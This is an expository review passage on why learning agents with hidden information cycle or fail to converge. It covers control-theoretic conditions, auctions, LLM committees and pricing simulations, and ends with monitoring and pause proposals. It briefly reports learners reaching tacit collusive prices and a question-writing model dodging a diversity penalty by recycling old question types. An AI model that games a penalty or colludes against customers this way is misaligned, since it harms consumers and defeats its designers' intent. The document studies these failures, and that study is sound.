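If agents influence the same hidden state, a proof can instead require that their observations reveal enough about it. One such condition is γ-observability. For any two beliefs b and b′ about the state,

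‖O(b) − O(b′)‖₁ ≥ γ ‖b − b′‖₁,

where O(b) is the distribution of observations that b predicts, and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute differences. For the noisy two-state sensor, γ = 1 − 2ν. It is 1 for perfect sight, 0.6 for a rescuer whose signal is wrong 20% of the time, and 0 for the blind agent.

*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (Liu, Szepesvári and Jin, 2022) uses a related condition, called α-weakly revealing. It requires the smallest relevant singular value of the matrix of observation probabilities to be at least α, so that no two mixtures of states produce the same distribution of observations. For the two-state sensor, α is again 1 − 2ν. Only the agents' joint observations need to satisfy the condition. For example, if one robot can tell which floor a victim is on and another can tell which side of the building, their joint observations may satisfy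 it even if neither robot's observations do alone.

Under this condition, the number of samples needed to find an approximate equilibrium grows only polynomially with the size of the game, including the number of joint actions and observations. But the players don't learn independently, because the algorithm chooses all their policies and uses all their observations. It returns a policy drawn at random from those it tried. It also has to evaluate every deterministic joint policy, which is infeasible in all but tiny games. With two actions and two observations, a single agent has 2⁶² effectively different deterministic policies over five steps.

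The guarantee fails for a player that learns only from its own observations. Liu and colleagues constructed zero-sum games with α = 1 in which such a player needs exponentially many episodes to do well, even against an opponent whose policy is fixed and known. If the player can see the opponent's observations and actions after each episode, as in a video game replay, its average shortfall from the best reward it could guarantee against any opponent shrinks towards zero.

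Agents must share more information to make the computation feasible. Liu and Zhang (*Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, 2023) proved that if a game has only γ-observability or only information sharing, finding approximate equilibria is PSPACE-hard, and so almost certainly infeasible in large games. When a game has both, their algorithm needs quasi-polynomial time and samples. In one of their sharing schemes, every agent receives the others' observations and actions one step late.

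If agents share everything they did and saw up to the previous step, the probability of each hidden state given that shared record doesn't depend on the policies that produced it. In the hider-and-seeker game, the hider's last action determines its room, so a seeker that learned this action one step later would always know where to search, and the cycle caused by an uninformative sensor would disappear.

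The exponent in Liu and Zhang's bound is proportional to 1/γ⁴, which is about 8 at ν = 0.2 but more than 6 million at ν = 0.49. The base of the bound depends on the number of joint actions and observations, so it grows exponentially with the number of agents. The algorithm returns an approximate Nash equilibrium in cooperative and zero-sum games and an approximate correlated equilibrium in other games, but that does not prove that separate learners would reach either one. Cars in one company's fleet might share enough information to use the algorithm, but rival firms normally would not.

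A looser form of sharing works if the state changes slowly. In *Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Settings under Partially Observable Environments* (Zhaikhan, Khammassi and Sayed, 2025), agents exchange beliefs about the state with their neighbours once per learning step. They can perform almost as well as learners that see the state, provided each agent knows how likely its observations are in every state. The method suits sensor networks in slowly changing surroundings, but not tasks like the two-state one, where the state can change at every step.

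### Two-player contests such as poker

The standard theorems for zero-sum games with hidden information assume perfect recall, meaning that players remember everything they have seen and done. The probabilities of the hidden situations behind a player's observations then depend only on chance and the opponent, not on the player's own policy. Perfect recall therefore removes the problem that traps the blind agent, whose own policy shifts its beliefs. The theorems do not cover the penalty game with hidden roles, which contains a catastrophic cycle for one player, because its players are memoryless.

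The opponent's learning can still prevent convergence. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) studies players that add up what each action would have earned so far and increasingly favour the actions with the highest totals. This resembles softmax Q-learning without forgetting. In continuous time, a set of starting points can change shape but not volume, so it can't contract onto an equilibrium. If the equilibrium gives every action some probability, the paths also stay bounded, and almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point again and again. These paths, like the orbits in rock-paper-scissors, are not limit cycles. The average policy converges, but averaging the policies of neural networks is difficult.

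Adding a penalty for straying from a reference policy μ makes the current policy converge. The reward for action a becomes

r(a) − η ln[π(a)/μ(a)],

where π is the player's current policy and η sets the strength of the penalty. In the zero-sum version, the opponent's penalty is added to the player's reward. The volume now shrinks, and the distance to the equilibrium of the modified game falls exponentially.

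Softmax Q-learning contains such a penalty in its forgetting term. In matching pennies, the reference is the even mix and η = 1/β′, so a high intensity of choice means a weak penalty. The proof assumes continuous time, and with finite updates a weak penalty may not be enough to make play settle. At α = 0.01, players in matching pennies settle only if η is above about 0.07. Perolat and colleagues likewise found that learning could diverge in Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker, when η was low.

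The penalty also moves the equilibrium. One of their examples is a matching game in which player 1 wins 1 if both choose the first action, wins 10 if both choose the second, and loses 1 otherwise. With the even mix as the reference, the formula gives these equilibria:

| Penalty η | Player 1 chooses first action | Player 2 chooses first action | Current policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.6% | 84.6% | circle |
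| 0.5 | 76.5% | 89.2% | converge |
| 1 | 67.5% | 90.2% | converge |
| 10 | 43.1% | 63.2% | converge |

To recover the original equilibrium, the players can use the equilibrium they just reached as the new reference and repeat the process. Perolat and colleagues proved that this sequence converges if every equilibrium of the original game gives every action some probability. Poker doesn't meet that condition, since a sensible player never folds a hand that is certain to win, but they conjecture that the result still holds. With neural networks in Leduc poker, their best run gradually reduced η to 0.05. The two players could then have gained a combined 0.10 by switching to best responses, compared with 0.12 for an earlier method. Changing the reference every 75,000 steps allowed convergence even with a very strong penalty.

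The theorems extend to some networks of pairwise zero-sum contests, but not to most games with mixed interests, such as pricing or traffic. Later papers on two-player games also aim for last-iterate convergence. *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* (2025) adjusts the reward change during learning, and *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2025) targets a stricter equilibrium that also requires good play after mistakes. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026) concerns algorithms whose error shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each update.

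The penalty method has also worked far beyond the games that the proofs cover. DeepNash, a neural-network version of the method, learned Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and about 10⁵³⁵ possible states. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it ranked third among players on the Gravon platform. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Vincent de Boer, a former world champion who played against it, said he expected it to do very well at a world championship.

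Strong play is not evidence that policies have converged. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained with plain policy-gradient learning to play a strategy game with hidden information. The agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. A moving average of the network's parameters consistently played better than the latest version. This is consistent with the latest policy still fluctuating, but averaging can also smooth out ordinary training noise.

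## Which changes to the learners prevent or end a cycle?

Designers often cannot choose the game their agents will face, but they can change what the agents remember, how much they explore and how they collect data. Several of these changes end the catastrophic cycle in the two-state task, though they are less reliable when other agents are learning too.

### Remembering the last action

When Barfuss and Mann let the blind agent remember its last action, it learned the optimal alternation between Left and Right in at most two updates, even at β′ = 400.

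The last action determines the state, because choosing Left always leads to LEFT. The implied belief is therefore certain under every policy, and learning can no longer shift it. Switching sides earns 2 more than staying, and no later difference in reward outweighs this, so each update pushes the policy towards switching. The high intensity of choice, which caused the cycle, now makes learning fast. From an even mix, the first update changes the log odds by 2αβ′ = 8, after which the agent switches more than 99.9% of the time.

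Memory of recent steps may not help if the missing fact is how another agent currently behaves. Suppose the seeker in the hider-and-seeker game remembers which room the hider was in one step ago. If the hider chooses left 90% of the time from either room, its last room doesn't help predict its next one. The seeker needs to know how often the hider chooses each room, and this changes from one batch to the next. If both agents start with policies that ignore the previous room, the learning equations are the same as without memory, so the policies keep cycling.

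Remembering an opponent's actions can end a cycle when only one player does it. *Memory Asymmetry Creates Heteroclinic Orbits to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) studies zero-sum games in which one player can react to the other's last action. Some reactive strategies consistent with equilibrium are stable and others are unstable, and learning moves from the unstable ones to the stable ones. *Global Behavior of Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Games with Memory Asymmetry* (2024) proves that players reach equilibrium from any starting point in matching pennies, but this is still a conjecture for zero-sum games in general. The result also depends on the other player having no memory, and the 2023 paper cites earlier work in which memory led to chaos or drove players away from equilibrium.

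### More exploration and a shorter horizon

Barfuss and Mann tested exploration and time horizon in a navigation task. A single agent moves north, south, east or west on a small grid. One patch gives a reward of 1 and the patch below it gives −1. Reaching either ends the episode, and the agent restarts on one of the nine other patches at random. It can sense only whether there is a wall directly to its east or west.

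An agent that saw its exact position quickly learned the best policy with γ = 0.99 and β′ = 50. It did worse with γ = 0.4 and β′ = 20, which give it a much shorter horizon and make it explore more. At γ = 0.4, a reward five steps away counts 1% as much as an immediate one, compared with 95% at γ = 0.99. The agent that could only feel walls earned more reward with γ = 0.4 and β′ = 20 than with the other settings.

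Exploration helps because the best memoryless policy is often random. An agent that always goes north after a certain observation could push forever against a wall it cannot sense. Random moves free it, although Barfuss and Mann note that this randomness is not directed towards reward. They suggest that a short horizon helps because an agent that doesn't know where it is gains little from anticipating distant rewards.

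Even with the best settings, the memoryless agent earned only about a tenth as much as the fully informed one. Remembering either the last action or the last observation halved the gap, and the last action was slightly more useful. Remembering the last action also shifted the best settings to a long horizon with more exploration. With the last observation, less exploration worked better, over a wider range of horizons. A designer who adds memory therefore has to tune exploration and horizon again.

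These rewards come from policies that had settled, so the navigation task does not show whether either setting ends a cycle. In the two-state task, more exploration does end the cycle. Changing the horizon has no effect there if β′ is fixed, because the stability limit does not depend on γ. If β is fixed instead, a shorter horizon can start the cycle. With β = 4,000, the blind agent settles at γ = 0.99, where β′ is 40, but cycles at γ = 0.9, where β′ is 400.

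With two learners, a shorter horizon sometimes helps. In the hider-and-seeker game with an uninformative sensor, lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.4 raises the limit on β′ from 14.9 to 22.3. But the neural networks playing matching pennies cycled less with a longer horizon.

The drawback of exploration in all these cases is that the agent keeps taking actions it rates lower. Reducing exploration once the policy has settled may not solve this, because the cycle starts again if the blind agent is still learning when β′ passes the limit.

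### Smaller steps

Smaller updates prevent overshooting but slow learning. At β′ = 400, the blind agent needs a learning rate below about 0.005. Two players in matching pennies need a learning rate below 0.0000125, and at half that rate they take about 220,000 updates to halve their distance from the even mix. In Jordan's three-player game, no learning rate is small enough at β′ = 400.

Barfuss and Mann suggest that an agent could recover some speed by detecting that it has entered a slow direction and then raising its learning rate. They describe this as safe, but in their two-state task it would be safe only below a certain learning rate. At β′ = 40, the blind agent spends most of its training in the slow direction. If it raised its learning rate above 0.049, its overall preference for Left or Right would start to swing.

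When training takes place in a simulator, the critic, which rates actions, can use the true state even if the policy cannot. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* calls this an asymmetric actor–critic. It would correct errors that arise when two states share one rating, as in Perkins and Pendrith's loop. The blind agent would still need small steps to avoid cycling, because it really does earn more from Right while it is mostly in LEFT.

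### A fixed policy for collecting data

In off-policy learning, an agent collects data with a *behaviour policy* that can differ from the policy it is learning. If the behaviour policy never changes, the implied belief doesn't change either. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025) prove in *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* that learning then converges.

Their agent keeps an agent state z, a summary of its past that it updates after every step. This could be the latest observation, a window of recent ones, or the internal memory of a neural network. After receiving a reward r and moving to the agent state z′, it updates

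Q(z, a) ← Q(z, a) + α [r + γM(z′) − Q(z, a)]

M(z′) = (1/β) ln Σ_b exp[βQ(z′, b)].

M is a smooth substitute for the highest rating at z′. It comes from entropy regularisation, which rewards policies for being random. The learned policy is the softmax of the ratings.

Let μ be the behaviour policy and B_μ(s | z) the implied belief while the agent follows it. The ratings converge to the solution of an ordinary, fully observed problem with the agent states as its states and the rewards

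r_μ(z, a) = Σ_s B_μ(s | z) r(s, a).

The transition probabilities are averages with the same weights. Because μ is fixed, this problem has a single solution, and each round of updates brings the ratings closer to it on average. The theorem requires learning rates that decline on a suitable schedule and a behaviour policy that keeps trying every action in every agent state. In a test with four states and two observations, 25 runs of 100,000 steps ended at the predicted ratings.

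Regularisation helps because it allows the learned policy to be random, which is often better when states look alike. The ratings would converge without it, since ordinary Q-learning also converges under a fixed behaviour policy.

Convergence does not make the policy good, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge. The blind agent shows how badly it can turn out. If the behaviour policy chooses Left with probability m, the learned log odds of Left are 2β′(1 − 2m). At β′ = 400, a tiny imbalance in the data is enough to ruin the result:

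| Left actions in the data | Learned chance of Left | Average reward in use |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 50.1% | 17% | −0.44 |
| 51% | almost 0% | −1.00 |

The learning has converged in every row, but holding the behaviour policy fixed removes the feedback only while it stays fixed. If the developers use the learned policy to collect data for another round of training, the next policy will favour Left, and the cycle will resume with one swing per round.

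Kara and Yüksel (2021), in *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs*, combine a fixed behaviour policy with memory. Their agent remembers its last N actions and the observations around them. They bound how much its learned policy can lose compared with the best policy that uses the full history:

4Cqᴺ/(1 − γ)², where q = (1 − d_T)(2 − d_O).

C is the largest possible cost of one step. For any two states, d_T measures how similar the next-state probabilities are under the same action, and d_O measures how similar the observation probabilities are. Both range from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical probabilities). If q is below 1, the possible loss shrinks exponentially as the window grows.

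In the two-state task, d_T = 1 and q = 0, so one remembered action is enough. Other tasks can require far more. In one of Kara and Yüksel's machine-repair examples, q is 0.7, γ is 0.8 and C is 4. The bound falls below 1 only at N = 17, where the table needs more than 30 billion rows. The bound is conservative, and in their simulations the loss fell as N rose from 0 to 2. The number of samples needed also grows exponentially with the window's length.

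### If the other agents keep learning

Both theorems cover a single agent, and Kara and Yüksel leave the multi-agent case to future work. If one agent fixes its behaviour policy while others keep changing theirs, its rewards and implied beliefs can still shift, and the theorems no longer apply.

If all the agents fix their behaviour policies, each one faces an unchanging problem and its ratings converge. However, each agent then learns to respond to how the others behaved during data collection, which may differ from how they behave afterwards. In the XOR game, where two agents succeed only by choosing different actions, suppose both choose Left 60% of the time while collecting data. Each learns that Right is better. With β′ = 40, both then choose Right almost every time and earn close to −1, which is as bad as the catastrophic case even though there is no cycle.

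### Planned alternation

The blind agent earns the worst reward when it switches policies once per batch and the best when it switches on every step. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* turns rapid switching into something the agent can learn. For a schedule of L steps, the agent keeps L tables of ratings and uses them in turn. Each update estimates future reward from the table for the next step in the schedule:

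Q_ℓ(z, a) ← Q_ℓ(z, a) + α [r + γ max_b Q_ℓ₊₁(z′, b) − Q_ℓ(z, a)].

After the last table, the count returns to the first. The behaviour policy follows a fixed schedule of the same length, and the tables converge for the same reason as before.

The blind agent can learn to alternate in this way. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses Left 60% of the time on even steps and 40% on odd steps. At an even step, the previous action has put the agent in LEFT only 40% of the time, so Left earns more. At an odd step, Right earns more. The learned schedule is therefore Left, Right, Left, Right, which earns +1 at every step. But if the behaviour policy favours Left on both even and odd steps, both tables favour Right, and the learned schedule earns −1. If the behaviour policy is the same on every step, the two tables become identical and the agent learns no schedule.

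The published experiment shows the same sensitivity. Its task has six states and two observations, and the authors collected data with three different behaviour policies for each schedule length. The table gives total discounted rewards:

| What the agent learns | Best possible | Results from the three behaviour policies |
|---|---|---|
| One deterministic policy | 2.63 | 0, 1.06, 2.63 |
| A schedule of two | 6.79 | 0.53, 1.06, 6.79 |

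The best schedule earned more than twice as much as the best single policy, but the worst learned schedule did worse than two of the learned single policies. How to choose a good periodic behaviour policy is still an open question.

A schedule can beat every fixed policy only if the agent state leaves out something relevant, because an agent that sees the full state always has a fixed policy that is at least as good. When something relevant is missing, the gain depends on the schedule's length. In another task, where the highest possible total is 10, the best schedules of lengths 1, 3, 4 and 9 earn 4.02, 7.48, 6.18 and 9.61. The best schedule of length 6 can't be worse than the best of length 3, because the agent can repeat the shorter one. Longer schedules also need more tables, and in a schedule of length L each table receives an update only once every L steps.

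A schedule can replace memory. In a T-shaped maze, a sign at the start shows whether the goal is up or down at the far end of a corridor whose cells all look alike. An agent that remembers only recent steps needs a window longer than the corridor, but a schedule of three works for any corridor in the paper's construction. If the sign points down, the agent waits one step before setting off, so it reaches the junction at a different point in the schedule, where the rule is to turn down. This policy was designed by hand, so the example shows that such schedules exist but not that the algorithm would find them.

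The convergence proof does not cover neural networks or ε-greedy learners, whose behaviour changes as they learn. With several agents, a schedule also needs a shared clock, which is not always enough. In the XOR game, for example, two copies of one policy would receive the same time and still have no way to choose different actions.

### Detecting that observations hide something

Designers may not know whether their agents' observations leave out anything important. Allen and colleagues' λ-discrepancy is a way to find out without seeing the hidden state. Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, compare two estimates of the same policy's value. With λ = 0, the estimate combines the next reward with the current rating of whatever the agent observes next. With λ = 1, it uses the actual rewards until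 the end. Values in between mix the two. The discrepancy is the size of the difference between the two sets of ratings:

Λ = ‖Q^λ₁ − Q^λ₂‖.

In Perkins and Pendrith's loop, both routes end in the observation C, but only the shortcut leads to a penalty. For an agent that almost always takes the longer route with γ = 0.9, the estimates are:

| Action | Rating with λ = 0 | Rating with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
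| Longer route | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Shortcut | 3.42 | 1.62 |

The one-step estimate for the shortcut is too high because it uses a rating of C that comes almost entirely from the longer route. The actual rewards include the penalty, so in this case the hidden difference shows up as a gap between the estimate and the rewards. The λ = 1 ratings are also higher for the better route.

Allen and colleagues prove that the discrepancy is zero for every policy if each observation identifies the state. They also prove that if any policy gives a non-zero discrepancy, almost all policies do. The exceptions can matter. For the blind agent in the two-state task, the discrepancy is zero at exactly the even mix, so a test would miss the problem if the agent had already settled there, though testing a slightly uneven policy would reveal it.

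In a few tasks, the discrepancy is zero for every policy even though the observations hide something important. In an example from Allen and colleagues, the agent sees two colours in turn and must then go up if they belong to the same family and down otherwise. Neither colour predicts anything on its own, so every rating is zero with either method. Adding one bit of memory with random update rules almost always produces a discrepancy.

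The discrepancy can also guide what the agent remembers. Allen and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal memory from step to step, with two outputs that each estimated value using a different λ. They added a penalty on the squared difference between the outputs to the usual training objective. This trains the network to keep information in memory that makes the two estimates agree.

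They tested the method on Battleship, a version of Pac-Man with short-range sensors, and two sizes of a task in which a rover samples rocks using unreliable sensors. In all four, over 30 runs each, it learned faster and reached higher rewards than the same recurrent network without the penalty. In the larger rover task, the agents without the penalty learned to leave at once for a reward of 10 and never improved. On smaller standard problems, both methods were already close to the best possible result. The theory applies only once the value estimates have converged, but the penalty helped before then.

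These tests involved single agents, and the method would miss some cycles between multiple agents. In the hider-and-seeker game, if the hider chooses in the same way from both rooms, the seeker's discrepancy is zero even with an uninformative sensor, because nothing in its past would improve its predictions under the current policies. The two agents' policies can still cycle indefinitely, because the hider's policy changes after each batch.

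## What do these cycles mean for the reliability of multi-agent systems?

A system whose policies keep cycling has no final policy to test. Suppose a group of agents runs a warehouse and keeps learning in a loop of 50 updates. For 40 of those updates it completes 98% of its orders, and for the other 10 it completes 8%, which averages out at 80%. Another group has a fixed policy that always completes 80%. Over a long period both groups fail equally often, but the cycling group's failures are concentrated in its bad phase. If failures are independent under any given policy, ten orders in a row fail about once in ten million tries under the fixed policy, and 43% of the time during the cycling group's bad phase.

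The cycling group's score also depends on when training stops. A developer who stops at a random update has a one in five chance of keeping a policy that completes 8% of orders. Testing every 50 updates would sample the same phase of the cycle each time, so the score would look steady. Testing five separate training runs once each would miss the bad phase about a third of the time.

Freezing the policies ends the cycle but leaves each agent with whatever policy it had at that point. A matching-pennies player frozen while it almost always chose heads would lose almost every round to an opponent that adapted to this.

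### When bidding agents fail to settle

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a broad survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) write that cycles need not be risky in themselves but can undo properties that a system's designers rely on. Their example is online advertising, where programs called auto-bidders adjust an advertiser's bids to meet a spending goal. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Such auctions are supposed to encourage truthful bids, because a bidder maximising value minus payment can do no better than bid what the item is worth to it.

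Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues (2024), in *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems*, studied auto-bidders with a different goal, which is to win as much value as possible without paying more in total than that value. Each bidder i multiplies all its values by a single number mᵢ to get its bids, and adjusts this multiplier continuously:

dmᵢ/dt = Uᵢ(m),

where Uᵢ is the value it wins minus what it pays. A bidder with money to spare raises its bids, and one that overspends lowers them.

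Two such bidders always settle if their values vary smoothly and the multipliers stay bounded. Three may not. In one market, each bidder values one item at 2 and another at 1, and the items link the bidders in a ring, so that each one sets the price that the next one pays. As long as every bidder wins the item it values more, the equations are

dm₁/dt = 2 − m₃, dm₂/dt = 2 − m₁, dm₃/dt = 2 − m₂.

The multipliers balance at 2. Unless all three deviate from it by the same amount, part of the deviation grows at the rates (1 ± i√3)/2, which also appeared in Jordan's three-player game and again describe an outward spiral. In simulations with smoothly varying values, three random starting points all led to the same loop. Rings of four bidders settled with high and low multipliers alternating around the ring, while rings of five cycled. With nine bidders in three linked rings, the motion combined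 two periods and never exactly repeated.

The advertisers' goal gives them no reason to bid truthfully, even if their bids converge. In an example from Paes Leme and colleagues, truthful bids win items worth 8 and leave a surplus of 1, while raising those bids by a sixth wins items worth 15 and uses up the surplus. Hammond and colleagues attribute the auction's loss of truthfulness to the bids' failure to converge, but the goal already explains that loss, and the cycle adds unpredictability to the bids.

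The cycle is also hard to see in an advertiser's accounts. Since the multiplier changes at the rate Uᵢ, the average surplus over a period T is [mᵢ(T) − mᵢ(0)]/T, which approaches zero as T grows if the multiplier stays bounded. The advertiser therefore meets its spending goal on average, even if it overspends during part of every cycle, so the cycle is not catastrophic by that measure. It also doesn't involve hidden information, because the model gives every bidder a perfect forecast of values and competition.

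The auction's rules affect the outcome too. If winners pay their own bids, all multipliers converge to 1 in any market structure, although scaling every bid by the same factor may then be a poor strategy. In a simulation of two linked rings, basing the price about 15% on the winner's own bid and 85% on the runner-up's was enough for convergence.

Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues later showed in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) that the same kind of bidding can be chaotic. They proved that a suitably designed market can imitate Chua's circuit, a well-known chaotic electronic circuit, as closely as desired. When bidders update in steps instead of continuously, two bidders and two items are enough to produce chaos, provided the steps are large. Large steps therefore destabilise two bidders that would settle in continuous time, much as they destabilise the learners in matching pennies.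 These results come from theory and simulation, and do not show that any actual advertising market is chaotic.

Hammond and colleagues cite Barfuss and Mann among the sources for phenomena "that do not occur in single-agent learning". That description fits Barfuss and Mann's chaotic penalty game but not their worst-reward cycle, which had a single learner. A developer who looked for cycles only where several agents learn would miss that worst-reward cycle, the original catastrophic limit cycle.

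### What has appeared in language models

In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no chaotic dynamics in the most advanced AI systems. Later experiments have found several kinds of instability in groups of language models, but most of these are not learning cycles.

Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, had committees of five language models debate 12 policy questions for 20 rounds. When they ran the models on their own hardware with all randomness removed, repeating a debate unchanged gave an identical transcript. Rewording or reformatting the question without changing its meaning often led to a different recommendation, and the committees' preferences usually drifted further apart as the debate went on.

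Commercial models produced different debates from identical prompts even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove most randomness. In one scenario, the fitted growth rates imply that the gap between runs grew about 1.5-fold from round 3 to round 20 when all members used the same model and had no assigned roles, and about fivefold when the members used different models.

Shimao and colleagues do not claim to have shown chaos in the strict sense. The models' weights stayed fixed, so their behaviour changed but not what they had learned. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) explains how a small change can spread. At each step, a deterministic model picks the word fragment with the highest score. If two scores are nearly tied, a tiny change can reverse the choice, and the other members then read and respond to the new text. The paper does not establish that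 this effect is specific to committees or estimate how often it happens in use.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) reports a pattern closer to overshooting. Groups of ten agents had to reach a target number together. The agents got feedback on the group's guess but couldn't see one another's guesses. Most groups using the small model Llama 3.1 8B got stuck alternating between guessing too high and too low. They could have escaped by taking different roles, as the separate agents in the XOR game do. Here too, only the actions cycled, because nobody was training the models.

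Training two models together can itself be a source of unreliability. In *IB-RL*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained one language model as a car salesperson and another as a customer whose budget and concerns the salesperson could not see. When both simply learned at the same time, the salesperson's reward held up for about 25 rounds of training, then declined as its messages turned into repetitive templates. The researchers call the decline unrecoverable, but they stopped at round 39 of a planned 90, so it is unknown whether the reward would eventually have risen again.

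*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a form of cycling in R-Zero, a training method in which one model writes questions and another learns to answer them. A penalty discourages similar questions within a batch, but the question writer can avoid it by returning to types of question from earlier rounds. Repetition across rounds rose even as the penalty fell, and the answering model's early gains faded after about three rounds. Returning to old questions resembles a cycle, but there were too few rounds to establish that the policies approach a repeating loop.

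Language models can also show recurring instability in training when no other agent is learning alongside them. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) describes repeated surges in the randomness of a model's choices as it learns to use tools and act over many steps. The surges occurred across models, tasks and training algorithms, but not in training on single-answer reasoning problems.

Joint training does not always break down. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports successfully training a language model to act as a whole team, using only a shared reward and without freezing any member. The method combined large batches with several other measures, so the result does not show that joint training would be stable without them.

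### Unstable prices and collusive prices

In markets, stable learning can be the harmful kind. Murthy and Pandey (2026), in *Failure Modes of Deep Multi-Agent RL in Asynchronous Pricing*, simulated two firms whose learning algorithms set prices between 0 and 2. Each algorithm, known as DDPG, uses one neural network to choose the price and another, the critic, to estimate how much profit will follow. The competitive price was 0.473 and the monopoly price 0.925. A collusion index places the average price p̄ on this scale:

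Δ = (p̄ − 0.473)/(0.925 − 0.473).

An index of 0 means competitive prices, and 1 means monopoly prices. The researchers compared firms that changed their prices at the same time to firms that changed them at random times, once per unit of time on average. They also varied how long it took each firm to see its rival's new price.

| Price changes | Delay in seeing the rival's price | Collusion index (five runs) |
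|---|---|---|
| simultaneous | – | 0.69 ± 0.11 |
| at random times | 0 | 0.36 ± 0.08 |
| at random times | 0.5 | 0.32 ± 0.09 |
| at random times | 1 | 0.28 ± 0.09 |
| at random times | 2 | 0.30 ± 0.10 |

The evidence that irregular timing lowers prices is fairly strong. Firms that acted at random times had an index of only 0.40 even when they made decisions at the same average rate as the simultaneous firms, so the effect doesn't seem to come from the simultaneous firms making twice as many decisions in the original comparison. The effect of the delay is less certain. The differences between delays are no larger than the variation between runs, and the published significance tests compare each delay only with simultaneous pricing. When firms changed prices twice per unit of time, the index fell steadily from 0.40 to 0.21 as the delay grew, but it showed no clear trend when they changed prices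 once every two units.

Murthy and Pandey call the high prices of the simultaneous firms a tacit cartel. The other failure mode they describe is a breakdown of the critic, which occurred when firms changed prices five times per unit of time with a delay of 1. In two of five runs, prices climbed past the monopoly level and the index exceeded 1.9. In the other three, the index ended at about 0.35.

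None of these five runs had an index near their average of 1.03, which would indicate an almost perfect cartel. To produce that average, the two failed runs must have had an index of about 2.05, or a price near 1.40. At that price, each firm would earn about 0.20 per unit of time under the study's demand formula, compared with 0.22 at the competitive price and 0.34 at the monopoly price. The breakdown therefore leaves both the firms and their customers worse off, whereas collusion benefits the firms at their customers' expense.

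The simultaneous firms' prices rose to a plateau and stayed there, and the failed runs escalated in one direction, so neither failure is a limit cycle. A monitor that checked only for instability would miss the cartel because its prices are stable, and one that checked only the average price would not distinguish the cartel from the breakdown.

The result may not carry over to other markets or algorithms. The simulations had only two firms and 300 training episodes, and more training might have produced collusion despite the delay. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, found that when algorithms use a competitor's past prices, the effect of irregular timing depends on what kind of information the algorithms have.

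### Would standard tests reveal a cycle?

A benchmark can reveal a cycle caused by hidden information only if that information matters for the task. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2026) compared agents trained with and without memory, under matched conditions, in 37 widely used cooperative test scenarios where agents have only a partial view. Only 43% of the scenarios required memory for high rewards, and memoryless agents did as well in over half. All the trained policies carried some information about the past, but it often made no difference to the score.

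An earlier study by the same group, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, shows how agents can succeed without observing anything. Four agents had to predict one another's actions, and each could normally see what its two neighbours had just done. The researchers also trained blind agents, which received no observations at all. These learned fixed habits that the others could rely on:

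| Agents | Score with the partners they trained with | Score after two fixed strangers replaced partners |
|---|---|---|
| With observations and memory | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| With observations only | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Blind, with a memory network | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Blind, without memory | 9.23 | 4.62 |

When agents were instead trained from scratch alongside two partners that repeated fixed sequences of actions from a random starting point, those with memory learned to follow the sequences, but blind agents failed. The networks could therefore use their observations, but the original task provided little incentive to do so.

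A high score on such a benchmark is weak evidence that learners will settle when hidden information does matter. The two-state task would meet the audit's requirement for a meaningful benchmark, because memory raises the reward an agent can earn. But the audit's measurements assume that training has converged, so they would not detect a cycle by themselves. A test for cycles would also have to track rewards throughout training.

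Testing against a fixed partner can also make successful training look unstable. In Wang and colleagues' study, a salesperson model at first improved against a fixed simulated customer, then got worse as it adapted to a customer that was also learning. Yet the final model persuaded 89.6% of new simulated customers in at least one of three calls, compared with 84.6% for the best model trained against an unchanging customer.

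A good business result can also hide undesirable behaviour. *When Outcome Looks Right But Discipline Fails* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) describes a hotel-pricing simulation in which competitors' circumstances were hidden. A learner could earn plausible revenue per room without following the pricing discipline of the rule-based benchmark. The paper recommends examining the sequence of decisions as well as the result.

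### Monitoring, pauses and staggered updates

Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulation of safety-critical systems that keep adapting could require monitoring, enforced pauses, a return to earlier strategies when behaviour crosses set limits, or controls on the timing, size and frequency of updates. They also mention "reward reports", which document systems that keep learning after release. They acknowledge that research on these dynamics has mostly used small, abstract games.

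In principle, a developer can detect cycles by recording the agents' rewards and their action probabilities on a fixed set of observations after each update, then comparing them with earlier records. The blind agent's policy in the catastrophic run would match the one from two updates earlier, and in the matching-pennies loop a close match would appear after about 42 updates. The developer needs the rewards to tell a harmful cycle from a harmless one. This check would miss chaos, and noise could obscure a longer cycle.

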